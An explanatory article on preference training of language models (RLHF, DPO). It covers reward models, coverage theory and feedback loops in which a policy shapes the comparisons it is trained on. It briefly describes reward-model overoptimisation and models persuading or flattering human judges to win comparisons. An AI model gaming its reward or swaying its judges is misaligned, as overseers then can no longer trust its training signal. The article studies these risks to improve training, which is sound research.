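# Training on Human Comparisons of a Model's Own Answers, and the Risk of Feedback Loops

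## How comparison training works, round by round

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's choices between answers. A developer samples two or more answers to the same prompt, asks someone which is better, and adjusts the model to make answers like the preferred one more likely. The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT. Developers use comparisons because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, and because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes RLHF as now one part of a longer process that also includes training on example conversations and on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

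The model being trained usually writes the answers that people compare. Anthropic explains on a legal page about its training data that the model generates several responses to a prompt, human reviewers evaluate them, and the results feed back into the model. So the model's current habits determine what the reviewers see, the reviewers' choices change those habits, and the changed model writes the next set of answers.

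### One prompt through one round

The policy is the language model being trained, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. Before the first round, the developer trains it on example conversations so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing text. The developer also keeps a frozen copy of the model from this point, called the reference model.

Suppose the prompt is "Why does my bread come out dense?" The developer samples two answers from the policy. Answer A names under-proofing as the most likely cause and gives a test for it. Answer B lists nine possible causes. Each is a candidate, meaning an answer that a judge compares with another answer to the same prompt. Both are on-policy because the current policy generated them. An answer from an older version of the policy, another model or a person would be off-policy. Practitioners often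 use "on-policy" more loosely. Lambert notes that in preference data it commonly means only that the answers come from the current family of models.

The judge, who decides which candidate is better, can be a person, a model, or a person helped by a model. Some developers ask the judge for more than a choice. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale running from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, though the training still used only which answer won. Suppose the judge here picks A. This shows only that the judge preferred A to B, and both answers may be wrong about the bread.

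The choice goes first to the reward model, a model trained on comparisons to give each answer a score that predicts the judge's choice. In practice it is usually a copy of the same conversation-trained model, with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of the answer into a single number. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring one answer is a logistic function of the difference between two scores:

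P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores. Suppose the reward model starts out mildly wrong, with r_A = 0.2 and r_B = 0.6. The formula then gives A a 40% chance of winning. The judge picked A, so training raises r_A and lowers r_B, with larger changes the lower the probability the model gave to that choice. Training reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the judge's choice, here 0.91. If many such updates bring the scores to r_A = 0.9 and r_B = −0.1, the predicted chance of A winning rises to 73% and the loss falls to 0.31. Adding ten points to every answer's score would leave all the predictions unchanged, because they depend only on the gap between the scores.

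The reward model also scores answers that no judge has seen, which is why developers train one. Training turns a few thousand comparisons into a scoring rule for any answer to any prompt. Much can go wrong in this generalization, because the judge may have preferred A for its diagnosis, its test or its brevity, and one comparison doesn't show which.

Next comes the policy update. The policy writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (InstructGPT used one called proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. The policy does not chase the score alone. Its objective is to maximise

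expected reward − β × KL(policy, reference model)

KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. It is the average, over all the answers the policy might give, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model, weighted by the policy's own probabilities. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

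In a toy example, A and B are the only possible answers, and the reference model gives A 30% of the time. With the scores above and β = 1, a policy identical to the reference model has an expected reward of 0.20 and no penalty. A policy that always answers A has a reward of 0.90 but a penalty of 1.20 for differing from the reference model, so its net value is −0.30. The best policy balances reward against penalty by giving A 54% of the time, for a net value of 0.32. In general, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out.

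Real values of β are often far lower. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports PPO experiments with β = 0.05, and with β = 0.0325 for a larger, 70-billion-parameter reward model. In the toy case, a β of 0.05 would reduce the probability of answer B to almost zero. We can't assume the same figure in practice, because reward scales differ between models and a real run may stop short of its optimum. But the toy case does show how little the reference model can limit the change once the reward model scores two answers clearly differently.

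The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates the judge. Overoptimisation occurs when the reward model's score rises while the quality it should measure stalls or falls. The InstructGPT paper gives this as its reason for adding the penalty. The direct way to detect overoptimisation is to have people judge everything again, but this is expensive, so some experiments replace the human judges with a gold reward model, a larger model whose scores are treated as the truth.

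A round is one cycle of writing candidate answers, judging them, and updating the reward model, the policy or both. After the update, the policy can write new answers to start another round. It will now answer the bread prompt with a confident single diagnosis more often, so the second round's pair may well be two such diagnoses, and the judge's choice will train the reward model on some other difference between them.

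Whether old comparisons still help depends on their coverage, which is how well the answers in the data represent the answers a trained policy might give. Coverage gets worse as the policy moves away from the answers people judged, which is a large part of the reason to collect data in several rounds. Llama 2 is a well-known example, for which Meta collected data in 14 stages by Lambert's count. He also says that a typical contract with a data vendor runs for about six weeks, with judgments arriving in weekly batches, and that the team hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth batch. If the team cannot retrain quickly, it keeps buying comparisons of answers from a model it no longer trusts.

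### Training on the pairs directly

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains the policy on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. If the best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/β), the reward can be recovered from the policy and the reference model. It equals β times the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's, plus a term that is the same for every answer to that prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the shared term cancels. In the toy case, A went from 30% to 54% and B from 70% to 46%. The logarithms of those ratios are 0.58 and −0.42, and their difference is 1.0, the same as the gap between the reward model's scores. DPO therefore puts these log-ratios, multiplied by β, into the Bradley–Terry formula in place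 of scores and adjusts the policy until the formula predicts the judge's choices. The reference model remains in the calculation, and β still controls how far a given preference moves the policy.

DPO needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning stage, but it can still create a feedback loop. If a developer runs it once on a fixed set of pairs, no judge sees anything the policy writes. But if the developer samples new pairs from the updated policy, has them judged and runs DPO again, the policy influences its own training data, just as it does with a reward model. The DPO paper left open how overoptimisation would appear under the method, and whether a slight drop in performance late in one of its own runs was an example.

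### Three routes by which a model influences its own training

The policy influences its own training data most directly by writing the candidate answers, because judges can only reward answers they are shown. If the policy gives a certain kind of answer once in ten thousand samples, a data set of a few thousand comparisons will probably not contain it, even if judges would have preferred it. In longer conversations, the policy also influences the prompts, because the conversation usually continues from the chosen answer, which becomes part of the prompt for the next comparison.

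A model's answers can also change how people judge. They may persuade a reviewer of something false, or lead reviewers to expect a certain length and layout. The standard set-up does not account for this, because it treats comparisons as independent draws from a fixed set of preferences. Lambert points out that a person's preferences may shift as they label many examples in a row, and he considers the size of this effect an open question. He also asks whether the person who wrote the prompt should judge the answers, since people tend to reward agreement with what they have just said.

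In the last route, the policy or a related model writes the feedback. Model-written feedback means labels, scores or critiques produced by a language model and used in training. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, a model chooses between two answers according to a written principle. Anthropic gives an example on a page about personal data: "Please choose the response that is most respectful of everyone's privacy". *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias, for any prompt and any two answers, as any difference between the probability that people would prefer the first answer and the probability that the model judge would. This definition covers a judge that overrates long answers as well as one that shows self-preference, the tendency to favour its own answers beyond what their quality warrants.

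The three routes are worth distinguishing because they need different remedies. Replacing a model judge with people closes the last route but doesn't affect the first. Adding candidate answers from other models widens the range that judges see, but the judges remain just as easy to persuade.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgments are noisy but have little bias, while model judgments are consistent but heavily biased. The claim about models matters most for a feedback loop, because random errors tend to cancel out over many comparisons and a consistent bias does not. The rule seems to understate human bias, since Lambert himself lists flattery, length, formatting and the opening words of an answer among the things that sway human choices.

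### Influence is not yet harm

None of these routes is a fault in itself. When a policy writes its own candidates, the judge sees the policy's current mistakes and can correct them. Comparisons of another model's answers might never include those mistakes.

Suppose a policy opens half its answers with a needless apology, and judges prefer the version without one 60% of the time. Assume that β is 1, that each update reaches its optimum, and that each newly trained policy becomes the reference model for the next round. The share of answers with an apology falls from 50% to 40% after one round and to about 12% after five. If judges instead prefer the version with the apology 60% of the time, the share rises to 60% after one round and to about 88% after five. The policy has the same influence over its training in both cases, and the judges' preference determines whether the loop removes the habit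 or entrenches it.

If the developer keeps the original model as the reference in every round and the judges do not change, the share stops at 40% or 60% no matter how many rounds follow, because each new optimum is calculated from the same reference model. A fixed reference model therefore limits the growth of errors and their correction equally.

Reference data, meaning data from outside the loop such as human text or a fixed earlier model's output, can serve a similar purpose when mixed into each round. The best-known worry about loops of this kind is model collapse, in which a model repeatedly trained on its own output loses rare facts and styles and amplifies small mistakes. Lambert associates collapse mostly with unfiltered, repetitive output from a single model, and holds that human data, varied sources and strong filtering largely avoid it. This offers some reassurance about variety,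 but less about a bias the judges share, because a filter built on the same judgments would let that bias through.

### What developers disclose

The European Union's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on an official template (Article 53(1)(d); Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*). Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning", along with user feedback and synthetic data, some of it from Anthropic's own unreleased models. Google's equivalent document for Gemini (2026) also lists human-preference data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists human-generated text, data made by vendors, interactions with products such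 as ChatGPT, and synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. OpenAI therefore used output from its earlier models to train the new one, though it does not state whether any of that output took the form of preference labels.

People still do some of the judging. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic confirms that it pays workers for "preference selection", among other tasks. But cost gives companies a reason to use models instead. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while a model's costs less than a cent. He also reports that companies regard their human data as a competitive advantage, which gives them a reason to keep quiet about it.

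No leading developer has published the split between human and model judgments, and Lambert calls the balance in the latest models unknown. The EU template has a field for synthetic data but none for who judged the comparisons. An outsider can therefore establish that both kinds of data go into these models, but cannot tell from the summaries which kind led to any particular behaviour.

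## What comparing a model's own answers can and cannot reveal

A judge comparing two bad answers can still pick a winner. Suppose both answers to the bread question recommend baking at 90 °C, which is too cool to bake a loaf properly, and the judge picks one because its layout is clearer. The label is the same as it would be if both answers were sound, and training makes the model more likely to give the winning answer, including the wrong temperature.

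Because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores, a wrong temperature that lowers both answers' scores by three points leaves the predicted choice unchanged. *Poolwise* (2026) gives the general rule that a score adjustment has no effect on the Bradley–Terry loss, the accuracy on pairs or the ranking within a prompt if it is added to every answer to that prompt. The adjustment can depend only on the prompt or on what its answers have in common. So even if a reward model predicts judges' choices on new pairs very well, an auditor can't conclude that its scores reflect flaws both answers share. For the same reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

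Shifting the score of every answer the policy could write by the same amount does no harm, because the best policy, like the comparisons, depends only on score differences. Harm occurs when the answers in the data share a flaw that other possible answers lack. If they all give the wrong temperature, an answer with the right one should score three points higher, but these comparisons don't train the reward model to add those points.

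Ratings on an absolute scale would preserve some of the information that comparisons discard. If a rater gives both bread answers 2 out of 10, a model trained to match the ratings is penalized for scoring the answers at 8, as the analysis in *Poolwise* shows. This helps only if the rater notices the temperature error.

The reward model can also learn about the flaw from other prompts, because it scores features of answers rather than each answer separately. If answers with wrong temperatures lose in comparisons about cakes, it may give both bread answers lower scores. But *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that scores are comparable only between answers or features connected by similar training comparisons. So the reward model needs pairs in which one answer has the flaw and the other doesn't.

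### How much one label can teach

Write an answer's score as w × f + g, where f is the amount of some feature in the answer, w is the feature's weight, and g covers everything else. For a pair A and B, let d be the difference in f, and let p be the predicted chance that A wins. Let y be 1 if A does win and 0 if it loses. The logarithm of the probability of the label is

y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)

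Since p is a logistic function of the score difference, the derivative of this expression with respect to w is (y − p) × d. Fisher information, the standard measure of how tightly data pin down a parameter, is the average of that derivative squared. The average of (y − p)² is p(1 − p), so

information about w from one label = p(1 − p) × d²

Information from independent labels adds up. If there are many labels and w is the only unknown, the standard error of the estimate of w is about one divided by the square root of the total information.

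If two answers are identical in the feature, d is zero and the label carries no information about w, whoever wins. The other factor, p(1 − p), peaks at 0.25 when the choice is a coin toss and shrinks as the result becomes a foregone conclusion. Take a flaw that costs one point, in a pair where only one answer has it:

- If the answers are otherwise equal, the clean one wins 73% of the time and a label carries 0.197 units of information.
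- If the flawed answer makes up the point elsewhere, each wins half the time and a label carries 0.25.
- If the clean answer is also three points better in other ways, it wins 98% of the time and a label carries only 0.018, because the judge would nearly always have picked it anyway.

A pair of answers with close total scores is therefore informative when the answers differ on the feature in question. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) similarly recommends comparing answers that are fairly close in reward, because its bound on the error in score differences has p(1 − p) in the denominator.

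This can be taken too far. Some features, such as length, come in degrees, and if two answers differ only in length, bringing them closer also shrinks d². The formula then peaks at a gap of about 2.4 points, where the judge picks the better answer about 92% of the time. That fits with *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026), which concludes that rewards with larger margins between answers are easier to learn.

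### When nearly every answer has the flaw

When one policy writes both answers, it also determines how often they differ. Suppose each answer independently has a flaw with probability q. The first answer has the flaw and the second lacks it with probability q(1 − q), and the reverse is equally likely, so a pair differs on the flaw with probability 2q(1 − q). The table's figures are calculated from this formula for 10,000 pairs. The last column assumes that the flaw lowers an answer's score by one point, that the answers are otherwise equal, and that the size of this reduction is the only thing to estimate.

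| Share of answers with the flaw | Pairs that differ on it | Pairs in which both have it | Standard error of the estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 198 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 2,500 | 0.03 |
| 99% | 198 | 9,801 | 0.16 |
| 99.9% | 20 | 9,980 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0 | 10,000 | no estimate possible |

A flaw found in 1% of a model's answers produces as many pairs where only one answer has the flaw as a flaw found in 99% of them. The weak signal does little damage at 1% because the flaw is rare, but at 99% almost every comparison is between two flawed answers, and training rewards one of them for something other than avoiding the flaw.

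In this idealized case, a habit at 99% can still be corrected, because 198 useful pairs are enough to estimate a one-point penalty reasonably well. At 99.9%, the standard error is half the size of the effect, and getting 198 useful pairs would take about 99,000 comparisons. The estimate is harder for a real reward model, which must learn many weights at once. A habit therefore gets harder to correct from the model's own pairs once it is nearly universal. A developer who acts when it affects half the answers has about 25 times as many useful pairs as one who waits until 99%. Judges may also have liked the habit at first, so that by the time the developer tells them to penalize it, most of the pairs that could have reversed it no longer occur.

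Pairing the policy's answers with clean answers from elsewhere would restore the evidence. When q is 99%, 9,900 of 10,000 such pairs would differ. This is one reason to experiment with other sources of candidates.

The formula assumes that q is the same for every prompt. If the policy always shows the flaw on half the prompts and never on the other half, the overall share is 50%, but no pair differs. Any variation in q between prompts makes the number of differing pairs lower than the formula gives for the average q. Someone checking a data set therefore needs several answers to each prompt to see how often they differ, because the overall frequency of a flaw isn't enough to tell.

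### Coverage, and what two kinds of training need from it

Coverage extends this reasoning from one flaw to every answer a policy might give. The simplest formal version compares an answer's probability under the policy with its probability in the data, as a ratio. If a trained policy gives some answer 20% of the time and the data contain it 0.1% of the time, the ratio for that answer is 200. If the data can never contain it, the ratio is infinite. If C is the largest ratio over all prompts and answers, a reward model's average squared error on the policy's answers is at most C times its average squared error on the data.

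Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, used this idea to distinguish offline contrastive methods, such as a single run of DPO on a fixed set of pairs, from what they call online methods. The online methods fit a reward model to the same pairs, then use it to score new answers from the policy. Neither kind of method collects new human judgments. The analysis assumes that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, that true rewards are bounded, and that the pairs come from the reference model.

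They show that offline methods need global coverage, while local coverage is enough for online methods. Global coverage means that, for some constant C, no possible policy gives any answer more than C times the probability the reference model gives it. For any answer, there is a policy that always gives it, so the reference model must give every answer a probability of at least 1/C. This is impractical for real text. An answer of 100 tokens (the word pieces a model writes one at a time), each with a 50% chance, has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so C would have to be more than 10³⁰. Local coverage requires the limit to hold only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

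The proof that DPO needs global coverage is a small counterexample. There are three possible answers, and the reference model only gives the first two. If the best policy's probabilities for those two answers are multiplied by the same factor, slightly below one, both of DPO's implied scores fall by the same amount, so the loss doesn't change. This is the shared shift from the bread example, but here it does harm because probabilities must sum to one, so what the first two answers lose goes to the third, which no judge has seen. With β = 0.1 and an error of just 0.01 in each implied score, the policy gives the third answer 9.5% of the time. Because the reference model never gives that answer, the KL divergence is infinite and the training objective falls to minus infinity.

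Online training avoids this because the policy writes its own answers during training, and the KL penalty applies to whatever it writes. If the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, the resulting policy has a KL divergence of at most 2R/β from the reference model, which keeps it within the region where local coverage holds. The policy then falls short of the best one by at most an amount proportional to the coverage constant C times the square root of the reward model's mean squared error on the data. With scores between −1 and 1 and β = 0.05, however, the KL limit is 40, and the ratio for a single answer can reach e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded KL divergence can allow exponentially large ratios, and they assume that the local constant is reasonably small. The theorem therefore explains convincingly how DPO can drift onto answers nobody judged,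 but it provides a much weaker reason to trust a reward model at the settings developers use.

The paper also tests a partial remedy, which adds to DPO a KL penalty calculated on fresh, unlabelled answers from the policy. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49, and the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 44% to 50.5%. Win rates were still below PPO's, and the paper acknowledges that its theory may miss part of the benefit of online training.

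Another of their experiments shows why ratios between whole answers can make the data's coverage look worse than it is. They described 100 artificial answers by 16 features and generated 10,000 comparisons among only 50 of them. Both DPO and online training correctly raised the probability of the best answer, even though it was not among the 50. In a second set-up, where each answer was unrelated to the others, DPO raised the average probability of unseen answers without any information about whether they were good. So if answers share features, the data need to cover those features but can leave out many of the answers.

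### Why fresh pairs can make each round more useful

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, define coverage by how much features vary among a policy's answers to the same prompt. The current policy covers the target policy with constant C if, for every feature and weighted combination of features, the target's variance is at most C times the current policy's. If a share q of the answers has a particular flaw, the variance for that flaw is q(1 − q), which is half the chance that two answers differ on it. When 99% of the current policy's answers have the flaw and 10% of the target's do, the smallest possible C is about 9. A small correction gives the next round much better data. If one round lowers the current policy's share to 90%, C falls to 1, and 1,800 of the next 10,000 pairs differ, up from 198.

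The main theorem concerns DPO repeated in rounds, with new pairs drawn from the current policy each time and the original model as the reference throughout. It assumes that the judge follows Bradley–Terry exactly, that some choice of feature weights reproduces the target policy, and that the target still varies along every feature, which rules out a target that never shows the flaw. It also assumes that coverage improves in a regular way as the policy approaches the target and that each batch is large enough.

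The proof follows one round from labels to weights. Fitting n labels brings the policy's predicted choices close to the judge's, on pairs like those in the batch. Because scores are bounded, the logistic curve never becomes completely flat, so accurate predictions imply accurate score differences. The average squared difference between two independent draws is twice their variance (the fact behind 2q(1 − q)), so an error in a feature's weight shows up only as far as the policy varies on that feature. The coverage constant limits how much the errors that stay hidden can matter at the target. The result has the form

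(new error)² ≤ constant × C(old error) / n

where C(old error) is the worst coverage constant for any policy within the old error of the target. As the error falls, C falls too, and this makes the next error smaller still.

A toy calculation shows the effect. It uses the paper's worst-case value for C, which is e raised to twice the old error, sets the constant divided by n to 0.005, and starts from an error of 3. Over four rounds, the upper limit on the error falls to 1.42, 0.29, 0.09 and 0.08. If all four batches come from the initial policy, C stays at e⁶, or about 403, and the limit ends at 0.71. With batches a tenth of the size, the first round's limit is 4.5, which is above the starting error, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement.

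In general, offline learning from the initial policy needs a number of labels proportional to C/ε² to reach an error of ε. For on-policy learning, the number of labels has separate terms for precision and coverage, and the coverage term grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. The offline limit holds for any offline method, but Kim and colleagues prove it with an initial policy built to be as unhelpful as possible. Their measured gains are more modest. On a standard chat test, three rounds of on-policy DPO raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's length-adjusted win rate from 32% to 45%, while three passes over fixed pairs raised it to 41%. A reward model supplied all the preferences, so this experiment doesn't show how human judges would respond to the changing answers.

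The authors also propose drawing half the answers from a fixed distribution designed to vary the features as much as possible, so that the method no longer depends on the initial policy's coverage. For a single flaw, half the answers from that distribution have the flaw and half don't. Mixing it equally with a policy that always shows the flaw gives 3,750 useful pairs in 10,000, compared with none from the policy alone. But the design needs a list of features in advance, and a developer who could list the flaw would already know to look for it.

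### What the theorems leave out

Both sets of theorems measure success against a target that reweights the reference model's own answers. In the three-answer example, the "best" policy never gives the third answer, however good that answer is, because the reference model never does. If all of the reference model's answers share a flaw, the target's answers share it too, so a training run can converge perfectly, in the theorems' sense, without removing it.

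The bigger omission is the case where the judge makes systematic errors. Kim and colleagues assume an exact judge and note that training otherwise converges to the judge's own preferences. In that case, the policy learns the judge's mistakes faster when coverage is better.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models such a judge. The log-odds of a choice (the logarithm of the chance of one answer winning divided by the chance of the other winning) equal

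default + attention × true quality gap

The default includes preferences unrelated to quality, such as a taste for familiar formats. Suppose answer A is better by 0.5 points, the judge's attention is 0.6, and B's format adds 0.8 to the log-odds of choosing B. The log-odds of choosing A are then 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.5, so the judge picks the better answer only 38% of the time. Xing shows that if attention is constant and each answer carries a fixed bonus like this one, Bradley–Terry scores that include the bonus fit the choices perfectly. More labels from the same judge make these wrong scores more precise, and testing them on that judge's other choices doesn't reveal the error.

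A near-even split can mean that the answers are almost equal or that the judge barely noticed a large difference. A true quality gap of 0.1 with full attention gives a 52.5% win rate, and so does a gap of 2 with an attention of 0.05. Standard training treats both as a small difference in quality, and the choices alone aren't enough to tell them apart. The information a label gives about quality is proportional to the square of attention, so at 0.05 it is about 1/400 of what a fully attentive judge would provide on an equally even choice. This is a problem for the advice to seek out close pairs, since a pair that looks close may just be hard to judge.

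If judges' attention varies from pair to pair, the reward model can rank answers in the wrong order even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. Judges choose A over B and A over C 52.5% of the time each. They choose B over C 73% of the time, because B and C share a layout, which makes C's mistakes easy to spot. With equal numbers of each comparison, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their total wins, so the reward model puts B first because B wins about 60% of its comparisons and A wins 52.5%.

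Pukdee and colleagues prove that when no set of scores can reproduce the judge's choices, Bradley–Terry training finds the closest match averaged over the pairs in the data, with more weight on pairs that occur more often. This is especially relevant to a feedback loop because the policy determines which pairs occur. If the policy stops writing answers like C, only comparisons of A and B remain, and the next reward model puts A first, reversing its earlier ranking even though the judges behaved exactly as before. The on-policy theorem rules this out by assuming a Bradley–Terry judge, so the scores that training aims for stay the same as the policy changes.

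Some evidence suggests that real judgments have this structure. Xing analyzed human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two language models, and found cycles in the preferences between models that were too large to be sampling noise. Assigning each model a single score cannot reproduce these cycles. Uneven attention would produce them, but so could voters with different tastes or prompts that suit different models, and the votes alone don't show which is responsible.

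## Choosing which model writes the candidates and which pairs to show

A developer can change which pairs the same judges see by taking some of the answers from earlier checkpoints (saved copies of the policy from previous rounds), other models, or people instead of the current policy. The right mix depends on which mistakes the comparisons need to reveal.

### Four sources of answers

Candidates usually come from the current policy because its answers contain the mistakes users would see today, at about the same rate. Sampling an answer takes very little effort compared with judging it. The bigger burden is retraining quickly enough for reviewers to judge the latest model. Comparing the policy's own answers reveals little about flaws that nearly all of them share, as in the 2q(1 − q) example.

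An earlier checkpoint takes just as little compute to sample, and it is most useful against a habit that training created. Suppose needless apologies appeared in 10% of answers in the first round and appear in 99% now. If every pair compares a first-round answer with a current one, only one answer will contain a needless apology in about 8,920 of 10,000 pairs. But an old checkpoint doesn't help with a flaw the model had from the start, and many of the labels will address mistakes the policy no longer makes.

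Other models can supply behaviour that the policy almost never produces. Using them may cost money, and some companies' terms restrict training on their models' output. The bigger problem is that authorship becomes confounded with quality. If another model wins 80% of its comparisons and opens every answer with a heading, the labels don't show whether the judges liked the heading or something else about the answers, and the reward model may learn to favour headings.

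People can write answers that no available model would write. They can also correct a single error in an answer, which makes a pair that differs in almost nothing else. Human-written and human-edited answers are the most expensive source of candidates, because writing or editing takes longer than choosing. Human writers also differ in skill and have recognizable styles, so the authorship problem remains.

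### How developers came to mix their sources

Early evidence for fresh candidates came from games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on people's choices between short video clips of the agents' behaviour. In one variation, they collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, so rallies repeated without end. The early clips presumably contained no such rallies, so people had no chance to reject them.

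Meta's Llama 2 report (2023) applied the same reasoning to language models. It warned that a reward model can quickly lose accuracy when the policy starts writing different kinds of answers, so Meta gathered new comparisons from its latest models before each round of tuning. The report gives this as the reason for its procedure, not as the result of a controlled test. The two answers in a pair came from different variants of the model, sampled at different temperatures, to make them less alike. Although the report is a well-known case for fresh data, Meta used a mixture. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that Meta began with 1.5 million open-source comparison pairs and kept them in the data throughout.

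For Llama 3 (2024), Meta used several models for annotation after each round and took the two answers in each comparison from different models. The models differed in their training data and in their strengths, such as coding. Annotators could also edit the winning answer, which gave a three-way ranking of edited, then chosen, then rejected.

For Tülu 3 (2024), whose data and methods it published, the Allen Institute for AI combined answers from a pool of other models with answers from the model being trained. GPT-4o rated them, and the highest-rated answer became the preferred one, with a lower-rated answer picked at random as the rejected one. Adding the model's own answers gave better average results than using other models' answers alone. For Olmo 3 Think, a reasoning model released in 2025, the institute instead took preferred answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and rejected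 answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter one, so neither came from the model being trained.

### When fresh answers help

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) investigated when on-policy sampling helps. In their main experiments, they trained a reward model on existing comparisons and used it to score the policy's new answers, so no judge saw a new pair. Because the preference information stayed the same, any benefit came from the source of the training answers.

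The first experiment used an artificial problem in which each "answer" was a string of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and the true reward was known. In one version, the initial policy rarely gave the best answers, while in the other, the best answers were close to what it already tended to give. With the same total number of samples, drawing small batches often from the latest policy worked better in both versions than drawing large batches that became outdated as the policy changed. Outdated answers hurt performance much less in the second version.

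The same pattern appeared when they trained language models on rewards for length. One reward favoured the shortest possible answers, and another favoured answers close to the average length of 203. Each training step used 64 answers, but they varied the number drawn before refreshing the sample from 64 to 256. Frequent refreshing produced shorter answers and a higher true reward on the shortest-answer task, but made almost no difference on the average-length task. The gaps were widest when they cut 95% of the answers in the preference data to much shorter lengths, so that the data no longer resembled the initial policy's output.

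Fresh answers also helped in a more realistic test that used Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, and the AlpacaFarm instruction-following data. A gold reward model supplied the preferences. In the length experiments, DPO worked better with fresh pairs than with fixed ones when the policy had to change a lot.

These results are good evidence that a policy should keep sampling while it trains against a reward model. They are weaker evidence about which answers to show people, because the reward model learned nothing new during the experiments.

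### When a model's own answers are the wrong ones

*Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two rounds of DPO on three models, with off-policy and on-policy data in every order. The off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with answers from several models. The on-policy pairs came from the model being trained. PairRM, a small model that compares two answers, judged both kinds of pairs, so the preferences were consistent but didn't come from people. The table gives length-adjusted win rates, in percent, on AlpacaEval 2, an automated chat test.

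| Source of the pairs in each round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own answers | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| UltraFeedback, then UltraFeedback | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| UltraFeedback, then own answers | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own answers, then UltraFeedback | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own answers, then own answers | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

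Llama 3 did best when trained on its own answers in both rounds. Zephyr did best when trained on other models' answers first and then on its own, and reversing that order lowered its score by 11 points. Phi-2 improved little with any of the training, and its first round on its own answers made it worse. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B also did better with UltraFeedback than with their own answers from every starting point.

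Sun and colleagues explain this by proposing two stages of training. The first needs varied answers because the model has learned little about what the judge prefers, and the second, once the model has learned the basics, needs good ones. To separate the effect of variety from the effect of who wrote the answers, they trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama 3, which were better than the UltraFeedback answers but less varied. Used in a first round of training, the Llama 3 pairs raised Zephyr's score by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. Used in a second round, after UltraFeedback, they raised it by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for UltraFeedback. Zephyr's own answers still did best in that second round, with a gain of 12.5 points.

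The paper also proposes a quick test for choosing between the policy's own answers and outside data. For each prompt, a judge compares each of two policy answers with each of two outside answers. If the outside answers win more often, the test favors training on them. The policy's answers won 62% of comparisons for the initial Llama 3, 40% for the initial Zephyr and 23% for the initial Phi-2. (The paper's written formula inverts this score, but only this reading fits its procedure.) After one round on UltraFeedback, Zephyr's share rose to 66%, making its own answers the better choice.

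The test failed once in the main experiments. After a first round on its own answers, Zephyr won 58% of the contests, yet UltraFeedback helped it more in the next round. The training method also mattered. Llama 3 reached 40.6% with DPO after a round on UltraFeedback followed by one on its own answers, but it fell to 12.7% after the same sequence with SLiC-HF, a related method.

### How much depends on the preferred answer

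Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) emphasize the quality of the preferred answer in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. They started from the Tülu 3 model before its preference training, collected five answers to each prompt, and ranked them with a large reward model. On about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts, they kept the worst answer as the rejected one and improved the preferred answer from the second-worst to the best. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 25.8% to 36.5%. When they instead kept the best answer as preferred and varied the rejected one, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%.

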